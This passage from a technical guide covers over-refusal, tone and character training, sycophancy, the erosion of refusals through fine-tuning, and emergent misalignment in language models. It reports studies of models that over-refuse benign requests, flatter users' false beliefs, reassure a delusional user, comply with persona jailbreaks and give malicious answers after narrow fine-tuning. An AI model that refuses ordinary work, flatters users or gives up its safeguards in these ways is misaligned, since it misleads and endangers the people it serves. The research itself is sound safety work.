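If a model refuses benign requests because they share words with harmful ones, the training data can include both kinds of request using the same words. For example, it could pair "How do I blow up a house?" with a refusal and "How do I blow up a balloon?" with an answer. For the health service, one question might ask how much sleeping medicine an adult can take, and another how much to put in a flatmate's drink. If only the benign examples mention medicines, the model may learn to answer any medical question.

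Lu and colleagues add a separate stage before safety training. This stage pushes the activations for harmful requests away from those for harmless requests that resemble them, and draws the activations within each group closer together. Refusal training should then cause the model to refuse fewer of the harmless requests. They report fewer false refusals with little loss of safety or general ability.

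The wording of the refusals in the training data also matters. Kim and Kim trained base models on 1,024 ordinary examples and 256 harmful requests, changing only how the replies to the harmful requests were written. Some replies had both a refusal sentence and a reason, while others had only one of the two. The table shows how Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B responded to benign prompts from XSTest and harmful ones from MaliciousInstruct.

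| Reply to harmful training requests | Benign answered: Llama, Mistral | Harmful answered: Llama, Mistral |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal sentence and reason | 39%, 49% | 2%, 0% |
| Refusal sentence only | 48%, 56% | 2%, 1% |
| Reason only | 71%, 75% | 6%, 6% |
| Reason that names the requested act | 80%, 83% | 5%, 8% |

After training on reasons alone, Llama explained how to inflate a balloon. When asked the question about a house, it withheld the instructions and warned of the danger and illegality, without a stock apology. Even moving the refusal sentence to the end of the reply raised Llama's share of benign answers from 39% to 60%.

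The small rises in harmful compliance are still a drawback of the method. Average scores on six capability tests changed by less than one point, although Llama's MMLU score fell by about six points. Both studies started from base models, so they provide only indirect evidence about chat models that already strongly tend to refuse.

### Giving the safe part of an answer

Some requests are too risky to answer in full but don't warrant a flat refusal. A shopkeeper who asks about shoplifting could get advice on store layout and warning signs, without instructions for defeating security tags. The training by Yuan and colleagues rewards this kind of response.

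*Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) takes a related approach with reinforcement learning and grades refusals on a five-level scale. A partial answer or useful safe alternative is level 2, a standard refusal is level 3, and a reply that scolds the user or refuses even safe related requests is level 5. *ALTSTEER* (2026) aims for similar behaviour by steering a model first towards refusal and then towards a constructive alternative.

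Partial answers can hide false refusals. Someone who asks how to prepare a fish should get a full answer, so a vague reply about kitchen safety is still a failure. Kim and Kim did not count partial refusals or overly cautious replies to benign prompts as compliance. Before testing, a developer should decide which prompts call for a full answer and which call for a partial one.

### An acceptance test

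The developer should also set the pass mark before seeing the results. Suppose the health service receives B benign and H harmful requests a month. If a change lowers the false-refusal rate by f and raises the harmful-compliance rate by c, it is worth making only when

B × f > k × H × c,

where k is how many times worse a harmful reply is than a false refusal.

Suppose, in an invented example, that the service gets 9,950 benign requests and 50 harmful ones a month. In testing, a new adapter cuts false refusals from 40 to 10 of 200 benign questions, but the model now gives harmful help on one of 100 harmful requests, which it had previously refused. At those rates, the change would produce about 1,490 more useful answers and 0.5 more harmful ones a month. However, one switch in 100 is compatible with a true rate of up to 5.4%, or 2.7 more harmful replies a month. At that upper rate, the change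 is worth making only if k, the number of useful answers that one harmful reply outweighs, is below about 550.

That may be acceptable for poor diet advice, but not for help with poisoning someone. For the most serious topics, the developer should therefore reject the change if it causes even one confirmed new harmful reply. The calculation also assumes that the mix of requests stays the same, but on a public service, someone who finds a wording that gets a harmful reply can reuse and share it.

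A reasonable minimum requirement for an adapter or weight edit is that it halves false refusals and that a paired test shows the drop is unlikely to be due to chance. A smaller reduction could justify a small change to the system prompt, because that is easier to undo.

The set of serious requests must be large enough to support the limit. Ruling out a true rate above 1% takes about 380 requests with no switches to a harmful answer. A 2026 biology benchmark, also called *RefusalBench* but unrelated to the earlier test of document-based answers, runs 15 requests that models should refuse five times each. Its pass mark is 95%, which allows three failures in 75 replies. All three could come from the same request, so repeated runs can't replace a wider range of requests. The benchmark also counts empty replies as refusals, so a broken model could pass.

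For the final test, the developer should hold back whole topics as well as individual prompts. If a service was tuned on questions about painkillers and antibiotics, the test could cover vaccines, contraception and mental health, with benign and harmful requests for each. When Wang and colleagues derived Gemma's false-refusal vector from OR-Bench prompts, the share of benign OR-Bench prompts it answered rose by 13 percentage points, but it answered only one more of 66 difficult XSTest prompts.

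Test prompts also need different wording from training prompts. Miao and colleagues reserved some of their distressed openings for testing. Lu and colleagues, however, trained on XSTest's 250 benign prompts and then included XSTest among their benchmarks, so their other test sets give better evidence of generalisation.

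## Changing tone and character

A model that refuses the right requests may still have the wrong tone. To make the health service's model warmer, a developer can put tone instructions in the system prompt, train the model on rewritten replies, steer its activations, or train it to take on a complete character. The methods differ in how long the new tone lasts, and each can change the content of replies as well as their tone.

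### Four ways to change tone

A developer can use a system prompt to describe the manner they want and limit it to certain situations. *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (Shi, Mehreen and colleagues, 2026) tested eight such prompts on GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 8B. Four set levels of warmth from minimal to extreme, one asked for warmth in every reply, and three restricted warmth to certain situations, such as messages with emotional content.

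Warmth made both models' answers to counselling questions more empathetic. As warmth increased, GPT-4o-mini's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 91.5% to 84.6%. With the prompt that limited warmth to emotional content, GPT-4o-mini lost about one point at most. The prompt for warmth in every reply raised Llama's mathematics score from 39% to 65%, perhaps because the detailed instructions also encouraged it to reason, but lowered its score on medical reasoning from 43% to 22%. The harm a tone prompt does may therefore depend on the model.

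Supervised rewriting changes a model's tone by fine-tuning it on rewritten conversations. The developer collects real conversations, has a language model rewrite each reply in the new tone without changing its content, and checks a sample before fine-tuning. The check matters because softening a reply can remove information. For example, rewriting "That dose is dangerous" as "I know you're in pain, but that dose is dangerous" keeps the warning, while "It might be worth double-checking that dose" drops it.

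Steering needs no training. The developer takes the difference between the model's mean activations on replies in the wanted tone and on neutral replies, and adds it to the activations as the model generates text. The effect lasts as long as the hook that adds this difference is on.

Character training aims to change the model's default behaviour, so that it keeps its manner without an instruction or a hook. It combines written descriptions of traits with two rounds of fine-tuning.

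### Open Character Training

AI companies use character training but have not published their full methods. Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) released the first open implementation in *Open Character Training*. They trained Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B to take on each of 11 characters: sarcastic, humorous, remorseful, nonchalant, impulsive, sycophantic, mathematical, poetic, loving, "flourishing" and misaligned. The flourishing character tells hard truths and puts the good of humanity first. The misaligned character gives subtly harmful advice and is intended for safety research. The caring and protective replies to the question about steroids came from models trained this way.

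The method has three stages.

1. **Written traits.** The developer writes about ten statements in the first person. The humorous character's list includes a willingness to tease gently as long as the teasing stays respectful.
2. **Preference data.** A larger model, GLM 4.5 Air, receives the traits in its system prompt and answers a range of prompts in character. The model in training answers the same prompts without the traits. Direct preference optimisation then treats the larger model's reply as the better of each pair.
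3. **Introspective dialogue.** The partly trained model writes 10,000 texts about itself, such as a biography in the style of Wikipedia, and 2,000 ten-turn conversations in which it plays both sides. Fine-tuning on these 12,000 texts completes the character.

The second stage can be written compactly. Suppose training has multiplied the probability of the preferred reply by *a* and that of the rejected reply by *b*. Direct preference optimisation pushes up

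1 / (1 + (b/a)^β).

At the start, *a* and *b* are both 1, so the value is 0.5. If the preferred reply becomes twice as likely and the rejected one half as likely, then with β = 1 the value rises to 1 / (1 + 0.25) = 0.8. With a smaller β, the probabilities must change more to reach the same value. Maiya and colleagues also added a penalty for drifting from the starting model.

The third stage can add details that are not in the ten statements. For instance, a Llama model with the nonchalant character generated text saying that its name was short for "Low-key Language Assistant Meta AI".

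To measure what had changed, Maiya and colleagues repeatedly offered a model two traits from a list of about 150 and told it to adopt one without naming its choice. A judge then guessed the trait from the reply. The researchers turned 25,000 of these choices into a ranking with the Elo system, which rates chess players from their game results. The three models' rankings had an average correlation of 0.44 before training and 0.87 after training on the loving character. Models also became less likely to choose traits opposite to their trained character that their written statements had not mentioned.

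Maiya and colleagues report little or no loss of general ability except in the misaligned character, but their results show one other clear exception. Qwen's score on TruthfulQA, a test of common falsehoods, fell from 54.7% to 47.4% with the loving character, a drop far larger than the standard error of 1.2 points. Qwen scored almost as low, 47.9%, with the flourishing character, which is meant to be candid, so warmth is not an obvious explanation. With the loving character, Gemma's score rose by almost three points and Llama's hardly changed.

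### How long the new manner lasts

*How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* (2026) found that most models prompted to play a role kept up its register across several turns but answered less consistently from its point of view. Assigning roles also made the models follow strict instructions less accurately. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which prompted characters weakened within a few turns, as the models' attention to the system prompt declined.

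Some models drift further from the intended assistant manner during long sessions. *ContextEcho* (2026) measured this drift in long coding sessions with 23 models from ten organisations. Compaction, in which software condenses the earlier conversation to save space, did not reliably reset the drift. A single reminder largely reset it, so developers who rely on prompting can repeat the tone instructions at intervals.

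Users may also ask a model to drop its character. Maiya and colleagues tested this by adding one of eight instructions to each of 500 prompts, such as a request to ignore any role-play and answer naturally. They then used a classifier to predict which of the 11 characters each reply came from. Models with a prompted character often reverted to sounding like a generic assistant. Steering preserved the character much better than prompting in Llama and Gemma but did poorly in Qwen. Full character training did best on average, somewhat ahead of the preference stage alone.

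In another test, the original model wrote the first reply and the trained model had to continue after the user asked for more. The first two rows of the table give the classifier's F1 score, where 1 means no errors. The other rows show how often a judge found the trained model's replies more coherent than those of a prompted or steered model.

| | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
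| In character, preference stage only | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.84 |
| In character, full training | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.95 |
| More coherent than prompting | 89% | 93% | 57% |
| More coherent than steering | 78% | 94% | 82% |

Steering often exaggerated the character. A Llama model steered to be sarcastic answered a question about vaccines with capital letters and a very long hyphenated word, while the trained version gave an ordinary sarcastic reply. However, GLM 4.5 Air both judged coherence and wrote the preferred training replies, so it may have given higher scores to models that wrote like it. The continuation test also covers only one turn, so it doesn't measure how well a trained character holds up over fifty turns.

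Results depend on the starting model too. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) found that several models could easily be prompted to adopt one character, but that it was much easier to train into Gemma than into Qwen. Describing the traits in declarative statements also helped. *PerMix-RLVR* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards makes a model's task scores steadier across different characters but can make it less faithful to the character. Part of that evidence comes from comparing model families, which also differ in other ways.

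A model can be at fault if it stays in character despite every request to stop. Someone who tells a joking assistant about a bereavement needs it to stop joking, so developers have to test whether a model can drop a character as well as maintain it.

### Mapping characters with the Assistant Axis

A model with no added character acts as a helpful assistant by default, but it can drift away from that role. To measure this drift, Lu and colleagues mapped how Gemma 2 27B, Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B represent different characters. They wrote five system prompts for each of 275 roles, such as consultant, jester and ghost, and asked each model the same 240 questions under every prompt, which produced 1,200 replies per role. A judge removed replies that did not express the role, and the researchers averaged the activations over the rest to get a vector for that role.

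Lu and colleagues then used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. The main direction was very similar in all three models. Evaluators, reviewers and consultants lay towards one end, and bards, ghosts and tricksters towards the other. The default assistant sat close to the first end. The Assistant Axis is a simple version of this direction:

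axis = mean activation as the default assistant − mean of the role vectors.

Steering away from the assistant end made models more likely to take on other identities. When Qwen was prompted to act as an economist, its responses normally still named Alibaba as its developer. After mild steering, they gave São Paulo as its birthplace. Stronger steering made the models write in a mystical or theatrical style.

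The axis is a useful scale, but probably not the only possible one. *Many Are My Names* (2026) builds a similar direction and uses it only as a measure, without claiming that it is the one true representation of the assistant. Lu and colleagues also expect a straight line to miss some of what defines the assistant.

### What drift looks like

Lu and colleagues had frontier models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns. The tested models stayed near the assistant end when they helped with code or writing. They moved away from it in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical discussions about AI, even though the simulated users were not trying to break the models' safeguards.

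The user's latest message accounted for 53–77% of the variation in the position of the model's next reply, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model moved from its previous reply. Drift is therefore partly a response to the current message, and practical questions can bring a model back. In one conversation, Qwen took on the role of a broker who sold inside information and answered several unethical requests. After a series of ordinary questions about investing, it refused the next harmful request in half of the attempts.

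Emotional conversations contain fewer such questions. One simulated user came to believe that they were uncovering a new kind of machine mind and mentioned that their family was worried. Qwen had answered cautiously at first, but by then it was assuring the user that they were not losing touch with reality.

A model's distance from the assistant only roughly predicts how harmful its replies will be. In a separate test, a model's position while playing a role correlated moderately (0.39 to 0.52) with how often it then answered harmful questions. Replies from the assistant end were very rarely harmful. But the demon role gave more harmful replies than the angel role, even though the two were about equally far from the assistant.

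### Activation capping

Activation capping limits drift by setting a floor on the activation's component along the Assistant Axis. If h is the activation, v is the axis scaled to length 1 and τ is the floor, the rule is

h′ = h − v × min(h · v − τ, 0).

Suppose a reply has a projection of 0.8 and the floor is 1.5. Then h · v − τ = −0.7, the smaller of −0.7 and 0 is −0.7, and subtracting −0.7v raises the projection by 0.7 to 1.5. If the projection is instead 2.0, the difference is 0.5, the minimum is 0 and the activation stays the same. Ordinary steering would add the same amount in both cases.

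Lu and colleagues tested capping on Qwen and Llama with jailbreaks that tell the model to play a harmful character. Without capping, their three models gave harmful replies to 65–89% of these prompts. Capping cut harmful replies by nearly 60%, so a model that had given 80 harmful replies to 100 prompts would still give about 32. It did not lower overall performance on four tests of instruction-following, knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence.

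The researchers chose the best of many settings using these same tests, so results may be slightly worse on new prompts. They also replayed the conversations about machine minds and social isolation with the user's messages unchanged. With capping, the models no longer encouraged the delusion or the isolation, and suggested contact with other people. These are single cases, and a real user would have reacted to the different replies.

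A floor calibrated on the default assistant may also interfere with a character the developer wants. Sarcastic and flippant traits lie far from the assistant in some of these models, so a playful character probably needs its own calibration.

The Assistant Axis varies by language. Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, computed the axis for Qwen3-32B in each of 31 languages. Cosine similarity to the English axis ranged from 0.38 for Swahili to 0.91 for Spanish and averaged 0.74. Two separate English runs had a similarity of 0.97, so random variation explains little of the differences between languages.

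Thresholds set in English did not transfer to other languages. The default state lay above the English floor in English but below it in all 30 other languages. If ordinary Swahili replies had the projection of 0.8 from the example, the cap would shift them by 0.7 even though there had been no drift. The shift would tend to be largest in languages with the least text on the web.

Yoo and colleagues measured where these states lie, but their measurements don't show whether capped replies would be worse. They relied on machine translation that no native speakers had checked. When they steered away from the assistant, using a language's own axis instead of the English one raised harmful assistance by only 2.1 percentage points. The choice of floor may therefore matter more in practice than the choice of axis, and a multilingual service should calibrate the floor separately for each language.

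### Warmth and accuracy

The best-known evidence that tone can affect content is an Oxford study, *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, *Nature*, 2026). The team had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 model replies from 1,617 real conversations to be warmer while keeping their meaning. They then fine-tuned Llama 8B and 70B, Mistral Small, Qwen 32B and GPT-4o on the rewritten replies.

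The original and warm models answered open-ended questions about general knowledge, common falsehoods, conspiracy theories and medicine. The warm models' error rates were 4.9 to 8.6 percentage points higher, depending on the subject, and 7.4 points higher on average after adjusting for differences between models and tasks. Ibrahim and colleagues also added personal remarks or false beliefs to the questions, as in "What is the capital of France? I think the answer is London."

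| What the user added | Extra errors by warm models, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.4 |
| Any emotion | 8.9 |
| Sadness | 11.9 |
| Admiration or deference | 5.2 |
| A false belief | 11.0 |
| A false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

The averages of 7.4 and 11 points match the 2025 preprint. The *Nature* abstract instead gives a range of 10 to 30 points. This is higher than any of the four subject averages and presumably describes particular combinations of model, task and context.

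The warm models' error rate was already about 7 points higher when the user expressed no belief, so only around 4 of the 11 points reflect greater sycophancy.

Standard tests would have missed most of this. The warm models did about as well as the originals on mathematics and on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, except that Llama 8B lost 8.6 points on MMLU. Refusals of plainly harmful requests barely changed.

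### Is warmth the cause?

Ibrahim and colleagues tested several other explanations. Warm replies averaged 734 characters, compared with 877 for the others, and shorter replies contained more errors. Adjusting for length reduced the effect only from 7.4 to 7.0 points.

Fine-tuning itself could also have caused the increase in errors. To check this, the researchers rewrote the same replies in a cold style, meaning direct, concise and emotionally neutral, and trained Qwen 32B, Llama 70B and GPT-4o on them. The changes in the cold models' error rates ranged from a rise of 3 percentage points to a fall of 13. The cold models made fewer errors than the warm models throughout, and the difference was statistically significant in 79% of the conditions. This is good evidence that training on these conversations doesn't by itself reduce accuracy. However, the cold and warm replies may also differ in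 other ways, such as conciseness, which could itself improve accuracy.

A system prompt instructing the same three models to be warm had similar but smaller and less consistent effects. Accuracy still fell by as much as 14 points in Qwen and 12 in Llama when users stated false beliefs.

The rewriting may have removed some content. Ibrahim and colleagues compared 50 rewritten replies with the originals. Even if all 50 had been faithful, up to about 7% of the full set could still have lost content.

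Shi and colleagues argue that the main cause is a mismatch between training data and tests. They built a larger set of 15,870 conversations from the same kind of source and trained three models on it, once with the original replies and once with warm ones. The table shows accuracy on three of the question sets both studies used.

| Question set | Llama 3.1 8B: original, neutral, warm | Qwen3-8B: original, neutral, warm | DeepSeek-R1 8B: original, neutral, warm |
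|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 66%, 64%, 60% | 54%, 49%, 45% | 49%, 35%, 44% |
| TruthfulQA | 74%, 65%, 65% | 82%, 73%, 76% | 73%, 70%, 71% |
| MedQA | 59%, 57%, 56% | 66%, 63%, 62% | 68%, 58%, 59% |

Training without changing the tone lowered all nine scores. The warm versions scored between 4 points worse and 9 points better than the neutral ones, and the average difference was close to zero. Most of the loss in these models evidently came from something other than warmth.

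This result does not overturn the Oxford study. Shi and colleagues fine-tuned only models of up to 8 billion parameters, whereas Ibrahim and colleagues ran their cold control only on models of 32 billion or more. Small models may lose accuracy after almost any training of this kind, and larger ones mainly after training on warm replies. In addition, the neutral replies were ChatGPT's unedited originals, so they may have differed from the rewritten ones in quality as well as tone. A decisive test would be to train the same models on warm, neutral and cold rewrites and ask them the same open questions.

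Shi and colleagues also trained models on an adaptive tone, which is direct for mathematics, professional for medicine and warm for emotional support. On MASK, a test of whether models contradict their own beliefs under pressure, the uniformly warm version scored below the adaptive one in all six comparisons. When they replaced the chat data with 4,803 examples closer to the subjects being tested, both versions lost much less accuracy overall. These results suggest that it helps to use warmth selectively and to match the training data to the task.

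Neither change solved sycophancy. Adaptive training on the closer examples raised Llama's share of non-sycophantic answers on a forced-choice test from 3.7% to 9.6%, so the model still sided with the user more than 90% of the time.

The finding about refusals may not generalise either. *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (Cheung and Yang, 2026) applied the Oxford style of rewriting to four small models and found that jailbreaks worked more often in two of them. Training on a public set of empathetic dialogues raised jailbreak success in Qwen2.5 7B from 40% to 75%. Ibrahim and colleagues deliberately included refusals in their training data, which may be one reason their models kept refusing.

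Cheung and Yang reduced the problem by making the users in the training conversations disagreeable and the assistant's replies warm but calming, so the model saw examples of warmth without compliance. Jailbreaks then succeeded less often than in the original models in all four cases, and the replies were still warmer. Changing only the users' messages also improved safety but lost the warmth. In one example, the new model responded to a request about torture by claiming not to understand it, so developers should read such refusals as well as count them.

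### What to re-test after a change of tone

*Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026), a review of research on model style, recommends testing a change of persona for accuracy and for agreement with false beliefs together, in the field where people will use the model. For the health service, that means comparing the original and changed models on at least these two measures.

| Test | What to include |
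|---|---|
| Accuracy | Open questions about medicines, since multiple-choice scores can stay level while written answers get worse |
| Users' beliefs | The same questions with a wrong answer suggested by the user, and others where the user is right |
| Emotional messages | The same questions from users who sound sad or desperate |
| Refusals | Harmful requests with and without jailbreaks, and benign requests that resemble them |
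| Persistence | Long conversations, and requests to drop the character |
| Languages | Every language the service supports |

Cases where the user is right matter because correcting sycophancy can go too far. *FIGS* (2026) gave eight recent models a system prompt that put accuracy first. All eight became less sycophantic, but most also more often withheld support that users deserved. Emotional messages can also reduce accuracy. When Shi and colleagues added emotional remarks to medical questions, the unmodified Llama's accuracy fell from 43% to 29%, partly because it sometimes referred users to crisis services instead of answering.

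To separate sycophancy from general inaccuracy, the developer can compare how much a false belief raises each model's error rate:

added sycophancy = (changed model's errors with the belief − without it) − (original model's errors with the belief − without it).

In a hypothetical example, the original model gets 10% of questions wrong, or 18% when the user suggests a wrong answer. The warmer model gets 15% and 29% wrong in the same two conditions. The suggestion adds 8 percentage points to the original model's error rate and 14 to the warmer model's, so the warmer tone has added 6 points of sycophancy. The other 5 points of extra error occur with or without the suggestion.

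Refusals need a separate comparison because steering can change how a model words them, and because training on a narrow set of examples sometimes causes misbehaviour in very different situations. If the developer used fine-tuning, training a second copy on neutral rewrites of the same conversations is also worthwhile. If that copy loses as much accuracy as the copy trained to be warm, reducing the warmth won't help, and the developer needs training examples closer to the questions users ask.

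## Fine-tuning a model without losing its refusals

Developers who can't get the right behaviour from a prompt often train an adapter. Even when the training examples contain nothing harmful, the finished model can answer harmful requests more readily than before. The size of the effect depends on the training method, duration and data.

### What each kind of training optimises

For a request x and an example reply made up of tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, supervised fine-tuning lowers

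loss = −[ln P(y₁ | x) + ln P(y₂ | x, y₁) + …].

If the tokens of a three-token reply have probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, the loss is about 1.02. Raising the first probability to 0.9 lowers it to 0.43. The loss depends only on replies in the training set, so training on pharmacy questions with helpful answers does not reward the model for refusing to help a poisoner.

Lambert points out that preference training also shows the model what to avoid, which supervised examples can't do. The worse reply can be a false refusal in one pair and a harmful answer in another.

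In reinforcement learning the model writes its own replies, and training raises

average reward − β × D(trained model ‖ starting model),

where D is the KL divergence and β sets how heavily drift counts. If the reward measures only medical accuracy, the second term is all that discourages the loss of refusals.

### The arithmetic of an adapter

The size of a LoRA adapter BA depends on its rank, the number of columns in B and of rows in A. For a 4,096 × 4,096 weight matrix W, an adapter of rank 16 trains

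2 × 4,096 × 16 = 131,072 values,

or 0.8% of the 16.8 million in W. For an input x, the adapted matrix gives

Wx + B(Ax).

A reduces x to 16 numbers, which B uses as weights to combine its 16 columns into a change in the output. The adapter can therefore change the output in at most 16 independent directions. This limit doesn't necessarily make its effect on behaviour small, since Arditi and colleagues found that a single direction can largely control refusal.

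### Losing refusals by accident

In 2023, Qi and colleagues reported that fine-tuning a chat model on ordinary, harmless data could weaken its refusals. Later papers repeated the warning, and *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) notes that as few as 100 harmless examples can seriously weaken refusals. Filters for harmful training data can't catch such examples. Deliberate fine-tuning can also remove refusals cheaply, so some researchers build safeguards meant to resist it.

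Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, measured the accidental effect of fine-tuning on refusals in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. They fine-tuned each model on 100 or 5,000 everyday instructions from Alpaca, either adjusting all the weights or training a LoRA adapter. A language-model judge then labelled replies to HEx-PHI, a public set of harmful requests. Each cell in the table gives the score before fine-tuning, after 100 examples and after 5,000.

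| Model and method | Harmful compliance | MMLU (general knowledge) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, all weights | 6%, 75%, 71% | 69%, 55%, 28% |
| Llama, LoRA | 6%, 2%, 45% | 69%, 68%, 65% |
| Qwen, all weights | 7%, 64%, 58% | 74%, 70%, 51% |
| Qwen, LoRA | 7%, 5%, 9% | 74%, 74%, 72% |

The runs that adjusted all the weights badly damaged the model's knowledge. MMLU questions have four options, so a score of 28% is close to guessing, and a developer who saw it would discard the model regardless of its refusals. The LoRA runs are a better guide to a careful project. Training on 100 examples did not weaken refusals, but training on 5,000 raised Llama's harmful compliance sevenfold while lowering its knowledge score by only three points, so a developer who tested only knowledge would have missed the change in refusals.

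Extra safety training before fine-tuning gave little protection. Guo and colleagues trained one copy of Llama on 256 additional safety examples and another on about 10,000, which reduced compliance with harmful requests to zero in both. Full fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples then raised it to 86% in the copy trained on 256 safety examples and 60% in the other.

Other studies found effects of very different sizes. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that LoRA training on school mathematics substantially weakened refusals in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, though less than training on harmful data did. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) cites work in which harmless fine-tuning raised the rate of harmful replies by only 6.5%. Ibrahim and colleagues included refusals in the training data for their warmth study, and their models refused harmful requests about as often as before.

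### Which examples do the damage

Earlier researchers blamed the loss of refusals on a minority of examples that change the weights in much the same way as harmful training data would. To test this, Guo and colleagues ranked Alpaca examples by their similarity to harmful data in this respect and trained Llama on the 100 least similar. Harmful compliance rose to 53% with one ranking method and 67% with another, compared with 76% for 100 random examples. In a copy of the model that had received 10,000 extra safety examples, compliance was 71% with the second method and 63% with random examples. In these runs, choosing examples carefully sometimes reduced the damage but never came close to preventing it.

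Harmless requests that a model currently refuses need particular care when used as training examples. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) examines when training a model to answer such requests also makes it answer harmful ones. A developer who is training away false refusals faces the same risk, which is another reason to include similar-sounding harmful requests, paired with refusals, in the training set.

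### What fine-tuning disturbs

Guo and colleagues argue that fine-tuning leaves a model able to recognise harm but breaks the link between recognition and refusal. Part of their evidence is a measure of how sensitive refusals are to small changes in the weights. For one block of weights, let g list how strongly each weight affects the log probability of a refusal to a given harmful request. Then

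sharpness = the largest average of (g · v)², over all directions v of length 1.

High sharpness means that a small change to the weights, in the worst direction, has a large effect on refusals. After fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, sharpness in the last layer's MLP rose 11.2-fold for refusals, compared with 1.2-fold for answers to science questions.

This rise in sharpness may partly be a symptom of weakening refusals. When a model is almost certain to refuse, small weight changes barely affect the log probability of the refusal, so sharpness is low. Sharpness tends to rise once refusals become less certain for any reason.

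In another experiment, Guo and colleagues replaced the damaged model's final-layer activation at the start of the reply with the undamaged model's. This restored 97% of the original preference for refusing. The result is weak evidence about where the damage began, because the model turns that activation directly into token probabilities. Replacing it would restore most of the preference even if the damage had begun many layers earlier.

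A simpler test gives better support. When the researchers made each reply begin with a refusal phrase such as "I'm sorry", harmful compliance fell from 86% to 35% in one damaged copy of Llama and from 60% to 2% in the other. The phrase contains no information about which requests are harmful, so the models must have kept much of what they needed to refuse. This agrees with Zhao and colleagues' finding that the harmfulness signal survives fine-tuning.

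### The first-tokens account

Qi and colleagues also propose that safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of a reply, which would help explain the effect of a refusal phrase. One test compares the next-token probabilities of a chat model and its base model at each position in a reply. In many models, these probabilities differ most at the start and then converge. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025) cites a related finding that the first refusing token usually appears within the first 20 tokens.

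*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) attributes this to language models continuing text consistently with what they have already written. Once training has taught a model to open with a refusal, the model tends to keep refusing, so later tokens need little adjustment.

An invented example shows why this would make refusals fragile. Suppose a model opens its reply to a harmful request with a refusal 98% of the time, and goes on to help in 95% of the remaining replies. It then complies with 0.02 × 0.95, or about 2%, of harmful requests. If fine-tuning on helpful answers reduces refusal openings to 30%, the model complies with 0.70 × 0.95, or about 67%, even though its behaviour after the opening is unchanged. If it instead stopped itself in 80% of the replies that didn't open with a refusal, it would comply with only 0.70 × 0.20, or 14%.

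Several findings count against a strong version of the account:

- Shallow training is not inevitable. *FalseReject* (2025) reports that models trained on its data, which teach careful reasoning about sensitive requests, differ from their base models well beyond the fifth token. *ShallowDefend* (2026) trains a model to assess a request before committing to a decision, and the difference from the model without that safety training is then greatest around the decision.
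- Models still register harm later in a reply. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reinserts the template tokens that open the assistant's turn partway through a harmful reply. The activations at those tokens separate harmful from harmless text more clearly the further the reply has gone.
- A refusing opening doesn't guarantee a refusal. In one of the damaged Llama copies, a third of the replies were still harmful after the words of apology.

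The evidence suggests that ordinary safety training acts mostly on the first tokens of a response, though it can also act on later ones. *Decoding One Safety Trigger Token for Balancing Safety and Usability* (2025) describes a remedy based on this account, proposed by Qi and colleagues: a form of supervised fine-tuning that protects the probabilities of the first few tokens while letting later ones change. This may help prevent accidental loss of refusals, but it would not stop a model from learning to open with a refusal and then comply.

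### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning can also make a model misbehave in response to harmless requests. In 2025, Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 programming tasks in which the assistant supplied insecure code without being asked to and without warning the user. The resulting model gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. For instance, it praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice. They used the term "emergent misalignment" for broad misbehaviour that results from training on a narrow bad behaviour.

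Betley and colleagues' headline result was that about 20% of answers to eight open questions were misaligned. Schreiber and Goldstein point out that Betley and colleagues chose these questions because they had already produced interesting answers. On 48 questions fixed in advance, the rate was 6%.

Two control groups helped identify the cause. Models trained on secure code did not become broadly misaligned, and neither did models trained on the same insecure code when the user had requested it for a legitimate purpose such as teaching. However, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) later found in *Conditional misalignment* that GPT-4.1 trained on the teaching version gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time when the test questions also mentioned a class.

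Training on data other than code can also cause the effect. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025), a team at OpenAI trained GPT-4o on wrong answers in eight other fields, including health, law and car maintenance. All eight datasets caused broad misalignment, and subtle errors caused slightly more of it than obvious ones. When asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on bad advice about cars suggested robbing a bank. Rewarding wrong answers in reinforcement learning had a similar effect, although a reward carries far less information than a written example.

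Wang and colleagues explain the effect through characters that a model learns in pretraining. A malicious or sarcastic character is more likely to give bad advice, so strengthening that character efficiently lowers the training loss, but it also makes the character's other behaviours more likely. Using a sparse autoencoder, they found a latent that was most active on the speech of morally dubious characters. Adding this latent's direction made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models.

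### Replications in open-weight models

Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the code experiment on 12 open-weight models with 4 to 671 billion parameters. In each of two runs, they trained one version of each model on insecure code and another on secure code, then compared how the two versions completed 240 neutral sentence openings. The secure-code version controls for any harm caused by fine-tuning on code in general. Only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, the two largest chat models, were significantly worse after training on insecure code in both runs, and three others were worse in one.

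Training on reckless medical advice, by contrast, made all 12 models significantly worse. Some of this is unsurprising, because several of the test categories concern safety and harm, which are close to the subject of the training data. Seven of the 12 also did worse on TruthfulQA, which is less closely related to that subject.

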